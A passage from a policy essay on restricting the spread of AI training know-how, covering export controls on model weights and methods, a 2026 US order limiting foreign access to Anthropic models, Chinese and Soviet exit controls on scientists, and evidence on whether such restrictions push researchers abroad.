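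Writing such a rule for AI would be harder. An advanced chip factory or a nuclear reactor is a large facility, so an engineer knows when he is working for one. But if general AI needed only thirty chips, a foreign company that looked like an ordinary software business could build it. A ban on helping any foreign AI project would affect thousands of people who build harmless products, while a ban limited to dangerous projects would depend on someone recognising them.

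### The short life of the control on model weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration made model weights subject to export control for the first time. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporting their weights to any country would require a licence unless an exception applied. Officials would normally refuse a licence for a company based outside the United States and 18 allies.

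The AI Diffusion Rule would have done little to restrict foreign researchers at American laboratories. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) exempts deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries. A Chinese citizen on Anthropic's or OpenAI's permanent staff could have kept working with the company's model weights without a licence. BIS was trying to keep the weights out of foreign data centres, and apparently decided that excluding foreign staff would do too much harm.

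The control also exempted any model trained with less compute than was needed to match the best published model, so it would have covered fewer models as open models improved. Open models have recently been three to ten months behind, so many models would probably have become exempt within a year. According to training figures Kaplan published in December 2026, most of that year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the control would not have covered them.

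The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS did not formally remove the entry for model weights until 19 November 2026. The new rule instead requires a licence for advanced chips that a data centre will use to give Chinese companies remote access to more computing power than roughly 760 H100s provide. A group that needed thirty H100s would be far below that threshold.

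### The letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department had meanwhile tried a much broader control on one company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected partners could use Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

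Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order of 12 June, which required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off everyone.

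Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports from a copy of the letter. He relied on two powers. The first is a 2018 law that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second lets BIS inform a single company that it needs a licence because its product might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

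Both parts of the order were legally doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and that the letter did not identify any product the models were needed to develop, produce or use. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

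Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June by allowing certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but the restriction on Fable 5 stayed in place. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then, according to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had changed its privacy policy so that it could collect users' citizenship and nationality. This could perhaps let it comply with a similar order without shutting everyone out.

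The episode is a poor precedent for controlling the use of AI products, but it suggests a quick way to control a secret training method. BIS can send this kind of letter to one company without first writing a general rule, and the letter could name the method without publicizing it. A training algorithm also fits the definition of "technology" better than a finished model does, since it is information needed to develop a program. Explaining the algorithm to a foreign colleague is an ordinary deemed export, with no dispute about remote access.

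Officials would still have to know that the method existed and which company had it, and show a risk that justified the order. Because the export rules exclude published information, the company could probably avoid the letter's restrictions by publishing the method, unless Congress or a court stopped it.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of banned and restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 23 of them concern AI. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require companies to get permission to export the other 26. The proposed bans include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information systems.

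The draft AI controls cover putting a restricted model on computers abroad, but they don't cover foreign customers' use of it through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In June, by contrast, Lutnick treated each foreign user's access as an export. The draft also exempts technology that companies or researchers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Moonshot could therefore probably keep selling access to its Kimi models abroad, but it might need a licence to publish the weights of a new one.

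The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the list is still a draft, but that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it came out.

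Chinese law defines a technology export as a transfer out of the country through trade, investment or technical cooperation. Selling a patent or providing technical services abroad clearly counts. An engineer who takes a job in Singapore is a less obvious case, and China relies more on travel rules to keep such people at home.

### Four people who know the same method

Suppose four people at a San Francisco company know an unpublished algorithm that trains general AI on thirty chips. One is an American citizen who plans to stay. Another is a Chinese citizen with a green card, and a third is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. The last is an American citizen who is about to move to China.

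The BIS rules in force in December 2026 would probably let any of the four explain the algorithm to a Chinese colleague, because the method would not be on the control list. They could still be sued or prosecuted for taking a trade secret. Now suppose that, after all four have learned the method, BIS starts requiring a licence to export it to China or pass it on there.

| | Learn new details from the company | Teach the method to a team in China | Use it in China without explaining it |
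|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen who stays | No licence | Licence | Probably no licence, on a visit |
| Permanent resident | No licence | Licence | Probably no licence |
| Chinese national on a work visa | Licence | Licence | Probably no licence |
| Citizen who has moved to China | Licence, because the details would leave the country | Licence | Probably no licence |

The two Chinese citizens may have the same education, relatives and plans, but only the one on a visa needs a licence to hear about next week's improvement. He may still discuss the method with the two Americans and the green-card holder, since none of them counts as a foreign person. He needs a licence to discuss it with another Chinese visa holder. All four workers would need a licence before teaching the method to a team in China.

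The last column is uncertain because the rules changed. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) counted it as a release when someone applied abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States". BIS rewrote its definitions in 2016, and the current definition of a release has no such clause. A prosecutor might argue that anyone who flies abroad knowing the algorithm is taking technology out of the country. That reading seems strained, because even a holiday in Shanghai would then count as an export.

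The emigrant could therefore move to Beijing, rent thirty chips and train the model alone, without a licence to release the method. He would break the law once he explained the algorithm to a colleague or let one read the source code. He might not break this rule if he gave the colleague only a compiled program that did not reveal the method.

If the Chinese national on a work visa had invented the algorithm himself, his knowing it would not be a deemed export, because nobody would have released it to him. He would need a licence only to pass it on to another foreign person or send it abroad.

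### Gaps that Congress or BIS could close

BIS could put a training method on the control list. It could also restore the clause about personal knowledge, or count every nationality a person has held, as the military rules do. Congress could end the exemption for green-card holders. These gaps exist because officials and legislators weighed security against other aims.

Ending the green-card exemption would extend the rules to some people who could pass a secret to relatives or former colleagues abroad, but it would also make permanent residents, who may have lived in America for decades, wait for permission to do their jobs. Removing the exclusion for published work would be harder, because a ban on publication would probably face the same First Amendment objections as any AI version of born secrecy.

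Another difficulty with the clause about personal knowledge is that much of what a researcher learns at a laboratory is tacit, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. A rule against using "technical experience" abroad could apply to that skill as well as to the secret algorithm, and the researcher could hardly leave the skill behind. A court would have to decide where a controlled method ends and ordinary competence begins. BIS could avoid most of this problem by naming one algorithm, but then the researcher could take everything else he knew to a rival.

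A rule like the one on chip factories would cover the emigrating citizen better. BIS could forbid Americans to work on certain kinds of AI training for Chinese companies without a licence, so the citizen would break the law by taking the job, whether or not he explained anything. The same rule would cover the green-card holder until he gave up his residency, and the visa holder until he left the United States.

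### Gaps that come from knowledge itself

Export rules also have gaps that no change in the law could close. A company can close an employee's account and take back a laptop, but a Chinese national who learned an algorithm before BIS controlled it will still know it afterwards. The rules work best before anyone shares a method, so officials would have to recognise that it was dangerous while very few people knew it.

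Officials also can't observe most conversations. The algorithm in this example might take ten minutes to describe, and the listener wouldn't need notes. If a Chinese laboratory used the same algorithm a year later, prosecutors would have to show that it came from one of these four people and that nobody in China had found it independently. OpenAI's chief research officer accepted that DeepSeek had found some of the ideas behind o1 by itself, so independent discovery would be a believable defence.

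The threat of prosecution may still deter people who want to keep an American home, career or passport, but it has much less effect on someone who has left for good. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese chip-equipment maker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, was an American citizen when the 2022 rule took effect, but AMEC's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese.

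## Travel bans and the monitoring of scientists, from the Soviet Union to China today

An American who knew a secret training algorithm could probably fly to Beijing without breaking any export rule. Exit controls would close that gap by letting a state stop people with sensitive knowledge from leaving. The Soviet Union kept most of its weapons scientists at home this way, though pay, housing and status were probably much of the reason they stayed. China now reportedly applies similar controls to leading AI researchers at private companies.

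Exit control differs from secrecy duties and employment contracts, which also apply to many of the same people. Someone bound to secrecy may travel anywhere but must not reveal certain things. A contract may forbid an engineer to join a competitor for a year, but the employer has to sue to enforce it, and the engineer can still go abroad. Exit control stops people at the border, before they have revealed anything. Officials therefore avoid the main difficulty with export rules on conversations, which is proving what two people said to each other. But exit control also stops people who would have kept the secret.

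### Britain's ban on emigrating artisans

From 1718, British law barred skilled workers such as wool workers, ironworkers and clockmakers from practising their trades abroad. A worker abroad who ignored an official warning to come home within six months could lose the right to inherit property in Britain. Recruiters faced fines and prison, and in 1750 Parliament raised their penalty to £500 and a year in prison for each worker enticed away.

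The historians David Jeremy and John Harris both found that many workers left anyway. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 without any drawings, reportedly posing as a farm labourer. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island. Port officials had no list of skilled workers and no good way to identify them.

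Harris also found that many British workers who reached France achieved little there, because one person rarely had every skill a process needed, and French fuel and materials differed. These gaps in skill may have protected British industry more than the law did. Parliament repealed the ban on emigration in 1824 but kept restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843. Smugglers evaded those restrictions too, but customs officers could at least search a ship for a machine.

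### How the Soviet Union kept its scientists

No Soviet citizen could leave the country without an exit visa, so officials didn't need to pick out experts at the port. They also had detailed records of who knew what.

Many nuclear weapons scientists lived in closed cities, fenced towns that did not appear on public maps. The laboratory that designed the first Soviet bomb was in one of them, Arzamas-16. Visitors needed a pass, and in the early years residents needed permission even to take a holiday elsewhere.

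Institutes that did secret work had a security office, usually called the First Department, which answered to the KGB. Its staff looked after secret documents, recorded who had access to them and controlled the photocopiers. Scientists needed permission to meet foreigners and had to report on their conversations. Reviewers checked papers for secrets before publication, and the security services opened mail from abroad.

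A Soviet citizen who wanted to emigrate had to ask their employer for paperwork, and often lost their job for asking. The visa office then asked whether the applicant had ever known secrets. Officials could refuse on that ground without naming the secret or saying when it would stop mattering. Alexander Lerner, a prominent Moscow specialist in cybernetics, applied to leave for Israel in 1971. Officials refused, citing secrecy, and did not let him go until 1988.

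The Soviet government also used secrecy as an excuse to keep critics in the country. The physicist Andrei Sakharov had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb but lost his access to secret work in 1968, after his essay on political freedom was published abroad. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, the government refused to let him collect it on the grounds that he knew state secrets. His wife, who was already in Italy for medical treatment, went to Oslo and read his speech.

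### What happened when the money stopped

Privileges, as well as police and visas, kept these scientists in place. Closed cities offered better housing, higher pay and better-stocked shops than most Soviet towns, and weapons work carried great prestige. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, salaries lost much of their value and leaving became far easier. If controls had been the main reason scientists stayed, a large share of them should then have gone abroad.

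Most of the scientists and engineers who left Russia's research institutes in the early 1990s did not emigrate. The National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996) cites an estimate that the institutes employed nearly a million scientists and engineers in 1991 and 650,000 to 750,000 in 1994. Only slightly more than 2,000 people a year emigrated from the science sector between 1990 and 1993, for a total of about 8,000, or roughly 2% to 3% of the decline. Of 35,000 emigrants from all sectors in the second half of 1992, only 74 had advanced research degrees.

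Institute directors told the council that many of their best people had taken commercial jobs in Russia outside science. The staff at Arzamas-16 fell from about 25,000 to 20,000, a smaller cut than at many civilian institutes.

These figures are based on poor emigration records and may leave out scientists on temporary posts abroad. At the Ioffe Institute, for example, about a hundred of the 1,200 scientists were away at any given time. Russia still restricted travel by people with recent access to important secrets, normally for up to five years under a 1996 law. Language, family and a lack of foreign offers presumably kept many others at home.

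A low average is also not very reassuring when a few people can do a lot of damage. The council cites an estimate that 10,000 to 20,000 people formed the core of Russian research on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. If one in a thousand had gone to work for a foreign weapons programme, that would have been 10 to 20 experts. Western governments worried enough about this to pay many of them to do civilian research.

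### Zippe and the centrifuge

In 1946, Soviet officials recruited Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer and prisoner of war, to help enrich uranium. He joined a group of captured and recruited Germans in Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, led by the physicist Max Steenbeck. Over several years they developed a light centrifuge that spun on a needle-like bearing, with a magnet steadying the top.

Soviet officials knew that the Germans and Austrians could reveal secrets, so they moved Zippe and Steenbeck to unclassified work for about two years before releasing them in 1956. Zippe had to leave without his notes. At a conference in Amsterdam in 1957, he realised that Western researchers were well behind what he had already built. The American government then paid for him to work at the University of Virginia, where he rebuilt the centrifuge from memory between 1958 and 1960 and described it in a report.

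The United States soon persuaded its allies to make centrifuge research secret, but Zippe had gone back to Europe and continued his work there. The European company Urenco later used centrifuges derived from his design, and A. Q. Khan took that technology to Pakistan.

The waiting period failed because Zippe's knowledge was still ahead of everyone else's when it ended. An AI researcher who knows only the latest improvements to language models would probably have few secrets left to give away after two years, since rivals have recently caught up within three to ten months. But a learning algorithm that nobody else had found could be as valuable after two years as Zippe's centrifuge was.

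### The engineers bound for North Korea

In late 1992, Russian security officials stopped a group of missile engineers at a Moscow airport as they were about to fly to North Korea, and sent them home. Accounts disagree about the date and the numbers, but the group included several dozen people, counting relatives. The engineers came from the Makeyev design bureau in the Urals, which designed missiles for submarines. Their salaries had become almost worthless, and a recruiter had offered them many times as much.

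Exit control worked here, but the engineers were unusually easy to catch. They all worked for one famous institute and were travelling together, with their families, to a country that had few innocent reasons to invite them. A single engineer with a tourist visa for a less suspicious country would have had a much better chance of getting out.

It is also unclear how much the officials prevented. Some reports suggest that other Russian specialists reached North Korea. Many analysts think that North Korea's Musudan missile, first tested in 2016, derives from the R-27, a Makeyev design. North Korea may have got the technology from visiting engineers, documents, parts or a mix of these. Most of the Musudan's early tests failed, so a shortage of experienced people may have delayed the programme.

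### China's published rules

New State Council rules on leaving and entering China came into force on 15 September 2026. Most of the 19 articles have little to do with technology. Article 4, the important one for AI researchers, lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if that person violates export-control, technology-trade or similar rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the article in Chinese and English.

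Article 4 also covers people punished for passport fraud or illegal border crossing, and people who endanger national security by breaking the law abroad. Bans on those grounds last from six months to three years, but a technology ban has no fixed term. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. That exception may well apply to many of the relevant cases.

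Lawyers disagree with some export-control specialists about how far the new power extends. Song and Guan (2026), of the Han Kun law firm, conclude that officials cannot bar someone from leaving just because of their job or employer, and that the rules do not create a new general system of exit approval. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), an analysis by the Japanese export-control body CISTEC, finds a clear legal basis for exit bans whenever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken a specific export law.

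Song and Guan's reading fits the wording better, since a technology ban requires a violation. But the officials who impose the ban also decide whether a violation has occurred, and China's draft list of controlled AI technologies could give them more grounds for finding one. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access or even a conversation could count as a transfer, and to take particular care when an employee joins a competitor abroad.

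Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), expects that outsiders will learn only from actual cases how broad the power is.

### What unnamed sources report

The most direct controls on AI companies do not appear in these rules. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. Previously, some AI engineers had to report their trips but did not necessarily need permission. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state companies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said officials now chose people at private firms for their importance to the country, regardless of rank.

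The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that some researchers have had to hand their passports to their employers because their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. Companies sometimes present this requirement as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance.

In late September, Bloomberg reported that China had extended the approval requirement to some families. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) identifies them as the spouses and children of people whose work officials consider paramount to state security. In *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*, 黃 (2026) writes that these relatives need permission even for short trips, but that this is not a complete ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій.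 Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays a report that officials plan to add more people over time.

| | Published rules on technology bans | Practice that unnamed sources describe |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Citizens who break export-control, technology-trade or similar rules | Founders, researchers and executives whom officials consider important |
| Travel | Allowed unless officials issue a ban | Only with approval |
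| Families | Article 4 covers only the person who broke the rule | Some spouses and children also need approval |
| Duration | No fixed term | Unknown |
| Notice | Written reasons, with exceptions for security and criminal cases | Officials tell people individually |

The evidence for travel restrictions on scientists is much weaker for China today than for the Soviet Union. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) notes that China's industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions in May, and that Reuters could not immediately verify the reported restrictions. They are still plausible, because China's secrets law already requires people in secret posts to get approval before going abroad, and officials could classify more AI jobs as secret.

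Controlling families would also make sense from the government's point of view. Soviet officials often let a scientist attend a foreign conference but kept the scientist's family at home, which gave the scientist a strong reason to return.

### The Manus affair

Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and moved to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy the company, for about $2 billion. In March 2026, Chinese officials summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to three unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. The founders could still travel within the country, according to Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving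 country* (2026).

According to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said he was not aware of the matter. In late April, China's main planning agency formally ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order was a single sentence with no explanation and referred to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company. The business was still within China's reach after moving its headquarters to Singapore.

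Manus was independent again by August. In October, Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reported that Xiao was free to leave China and that the company had raised more than $500 million. His travel ban had lasted about six months.

Officials seem to have used the ban mainly as leverage over the sale. It could do little to protect the technology, since Manus already operated from Singapore. The ban worked only because the founders went to Beijing when officials called them there, and other founders living abroad may well decline to go.

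### What an open society could copy

Democracies also restrict some experts' travel. Israel has barred Mordechai Vanunu, a former nuclear technician, from leaving the country since it released him from prison in 2004. He had served 18 years for revealing details of its nuclear programme to a British newspaper, and officials have repeatedly renewed the ban, saying he may know more.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most countries have joined, gives everyone the right to leave any country. Governments may limit that right by law when national security requires it. American courts would probably accept a ban on one person more readily than a ban on a whole profession. The Supreme Court treated foreign travel as part of a citizen's liberty in 1958, but in 1981 it let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American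 agents.

A government could avoid much of this difficulty by attaching travel conditions to a job that people choose to take. Americans with security clearances already have to report foreign trips, and their agencies can require approval in advance. Someone who ignores these rules may lose the clearance but can still leave the country. The rules are enough to manage a loyal employee who might be careless, but they would hardly deter someone who plans never to return.

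Taiwan has gone further. Since a 2022 change in the law, people who work on designated key technologies with substantial government funding need approval to visit mainland China during the work and for up to three years afterwards. Violators can be fined up to 10 million Taiwan dollars, about $300,000. This is probably the best model for an open society, because it restricts travel to one destination, for a defined group and a limited time. It would work far better for the thirty or so people who might know a secret algorithm than for the thousands who work at AI laboratories. An independent reviewer should be able to overturn a refusal, so that officials cannot stop critics from leaving the country, as the Soviet government did with Sakharov.

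In *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Alexander Yen opposes copying China's controls. He would rather keep researchers by offering better funding and fewer obstacles. But where the public has paid to train someone, he would allow cooling-off periods, repayment clauses or a duty to report later jobs. Repayment would do little to deter a researcher whose new employer could easily cover it. Reporting seems more useful, since officials would at least learn where people had gone.

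### What can leave without the expert

A travel ban does not stop a researcher from helping people abroad by video call. Soviet officials limited remote contact by watching mail and telephones, and they also watched meetings with foreigners. An AI company that isolated its staff in the same way would struggle to use foreign software or follow research elsewhere. China has instead added rules on remote help. Yen reports that investment rules in force since July 2026 restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging foreign training if these activities involve technology that China bans from export. To enforce these rules, officials would still have to find out what people had said.

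Publication makes travel controls even less effective. In 1963, eight years before he asked to emigrate, Lerner and his colleague Vladimir Vapnik published a method for teaching machines to recognise patterns, a forerunner of one widely used in the 1990s. Because the method was already public, keeping Lerner in Moscow could not keep it from other countries. DeepSeek also publishes papers and model weights, so travel controls on its staff can protect only what the company has not published.

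Experts who stay at home also go on teaching. A researcher whom China stops from moving to California can train more engineers in Hangzhou or Beijing. That suits a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, as the Soviet government did and the Chinese government does. A government that wanted fewer people to be able to build general AI would also have to restrict what its experts may work on and whom they may teach.

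## Whether restrictions drive experts away

Controls on experts may only move their work elsewhere. Experts can leave the country, decline to come from abroad, move to an employer the rules don't cover, or continue in secret. Controls can contain the work only if few experts respond in any of these ways. The best-studied case is the American campaign against Chinese economic espionage from 2018 to 2022. It probably drove some scientists abroad and discouraged others from coming, but the large majority of those already in the United States stayed.

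### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 to study aeronautics. He helped found what became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, did secret military work during the Second World War and applied for American citizenship in 1949. In June 1950 the Army revoked his clearance, alleging that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. Without clearance, he could not continue much of his research, and he decided to go back to China.

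Officials then stopped him from leaving because of what he knew. Customs agents seized his papers, and immigration officers held him for about two weeks. For the next five years he had to stay in the Los Angeles area, even though the immigration service had ordered his deportation as a communist. He finally left in September 1955, after negotiations in which China freed captured American airmen. About a year later he was running China's new missile research academy. China successfully tested a missile of its own design in 1964 and fired one with a nuclear warhead in 1966.

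Qian's case shows that losing a clearance can push out an expert who had apparently meant to stay. It also shows that an expert may still be valuable after a five-year wait. Any rocket secrets Qian remembered were old by 1955, but he could still organise a programme and train engineers.

One case cannot show how often restrictions drive experts away. Historians remember Qian because he became so important to a rival. Oppenheimer lost his clearance but stayed in Princeton, and Frank Malina, a colleague of Qian's who really had belonged to the Communist Party, ended up in Paris making art. Qian also had other reasons to leave, including an ageing father in China and a new government there that wanted its scientists back. The Soviet Union supplied China with missiles and advisers in the late 1950s, so China would probably have built missiles without him, though perhaps more slowly.

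### Departures during the China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) report in *Caught in the Crossfire* that in practice it mostly targeted university scientists of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose Chinese links on grant applications. They count about 150 academic scientists whom officials openly investigated and two dozen whom prosecutors charged. Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, was arrested in January 2021, and his laboratory then closed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

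Xie and colleagues used the addresses on 2.3 million papers to trace scientists with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later from a foreign one. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the study by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, gives 900 such departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%. Departures increased by 75% after the China Initiative began.

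Some of that increase would have happened anyway. If the 75% compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, and departures had been growing by nearly 7% a year since 2010. At that pace, about 1,800 would have left in 2021, roughly 800 fewer than actually did. An earlier release of the data showed a smaller increase, with moves to China up 40% since 2018 (The Washington Times, 2022).

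No one can attribute all 800 to the initiative, because the pandemic, a rise in anti-Asian hostility and better offers from China came in the same years, and the study had no comparison group that faced these conditions without the investigations. China had been running programmes to bring scientists home since 2006. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* reports that, among authors in leading chemistry, physics and life science journals, the number returning each year grew from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022.

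Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The respondents were volunteers, and Xie and colleagues warn that the results probably exaggerate the harm. Thinking about leaving is also a poor predictor of actually leaving. When the journal Nature polled more than 1,600 researchers in the United States in March 2025, about 75% said they were considering leaving, according to RIETI's *China in Transition*. The share who have left is far smaller.

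### People who stayed but did less

A better-controlled study suggests that most of the damage was to the work of scientists who stayed. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined a parallel set of investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. It compared 35,140 American life scientists who had co-authors in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had foreign co-authors but none in China.

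After 2018 the scientists with Chinese links published about 2% fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison group, and citations to their work fell by about 10%. There was "suggestive evidence" that more of them moved abroad, but so few moved that they hardly affected the result. The pandemic would not easily explain the gap, which opened beforehand, in 2019, and was wider in fields that relied more on NIH money. China's long border closure could still have widened it later.

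Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found effects on newcomers too. Ethnically Chinese graduate students became 4% less likely to stay in the United States after finishing their degrees. Chemistry World's *US–China tensions appear to be damaging countries’ science, analysis finds* reports that they also became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the country left at a 10% higher rate, a small change in absolute terms. If 30 in every thousand would otherwise have left in a given year, 33 did.

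Flynn and colleagues conclude that formal policy changes alone cannot explain these patterns, and blame perceived hostility. If they are right, a narrow control on AI research could drive away many people it does not cover, especially if they think officials are really judging them by nationality. Clear rules and a fair appeals process might prevent some of this, though none of these studies tested this idea.

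Even a few departures can matter. Stanford SCCEI reports that at a typical Chinese institution, one additional returnee was associated with a 17% rise in the citation-based quality of local scientists who had never worked with a returnee. The estimate controls for the institution's existing strength, but improving institutions probably also attract more returnees. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), worries most about the tacit knowledge returnees bring, such as which research questions are worth asking. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024), in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, argue that such moves may harm the United States less than many people think.

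### What "30 to 1" counts

In October 2026, several news outlets reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States, only one in China had "made the opposite journey", as The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) put it. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) described that journey as a move from the United States to China. A reader could easily conclude from this ratio that almost nobody goes back.

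The ratio does not measure that. It comes from Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which continues MacroPolo's work with a sample of more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Judging by how Carnegie labels the 2022 ratio, it compares people with Chinese first degrees who work in the United States with people with American first degrees who work in China. It therefore counts people by where they work, regardless of when they moved. Someone who takes a first degree in Beijing, earns a doctorate in California and returns to work in China is on neither side of the ratio. Qian would not have counted as the "one" either, because he took his first degree in Shanghai.

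| NeurIPS authors, as Carnegie counts them | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-educated people in the United States for each American-educated person in China | 46 | 30 |

The other rows are more useful for judging displacement. More of these researchers now work in China than in the United States, mainly because the number who train in China and stay there has grown. In 2025, 31% of those with Chinese first degrees worked abroad, down from 43% in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment suggests this is due to more jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules, but its data cannot separate the two effects.

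Researchers already in the United States have left much more slowly. Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's group, 13 had left by 2025, or about 2% a year. That period included most of the China Initiative. Of those who went to China, two founded companies and two took senior posts at large technology firms. McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, reporting for CNN, counted at least 85 scientists who had moved full-time from the United States to Chinese research institutions since the start of 2024, including over half a dozen AI experts.

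The effects of newer restrictions may not show up in these samples yet, because many of the people in them chose their country years ago. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) describes a $100,000 fee for skilled-worker visa petitions and a proposal to limit foreign students' stays to four years, less than most doctorates take. In a survey of foreign students who planned to finish a doctorate and stay, 18% said they would definitely not have come if such a limit had been in place, and another 31% said they probably would not have. But early figures for 2025 suggested that foreign enrolment fell less than some observers had expected.

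### Why most experts might stay

A researcher who leaves a leading American laboratory gives up a lot. Pay in Silicon Valley is often two or three times what large Chinese technology companies offer, according to Times Higher Education. American companies also have better access to advanced chips and employ many of the best researchers. Anthropic grew very quickly while it was hiring people to watch for spies, so security checks evidently did not deter most recruits.

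Nuclear and defence laboratories also recruit well, even though most of their scientists need clearances. Los Alamos has added several thousand staff since the late 2010s. The National Security Agency, which vets its recruits thoroughly, is one of the largest employers of mathematicians in the United States.

The American nuclear weapons laboratories provide decent evidence that experts will put up with vetting, but weaker evidence about AI experts. Someone who wants to design American nuclear weapons has nowhere else to do it, whereas an AI researcher who dislikes one company's rules can look for similar work elsewhere. The laboratories also mostly hire citizens, and nobody counts the people who never apply.

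Vetting also lets people do the work they came for. A ban would remove much of their reason to stay, and those most eager to continue the work would be the most likely to leave. If training needed only thirty chips, American laboratories would lose even more of their appeal, because researchers could work almost anywhere.

### Uncovered employers and secret work

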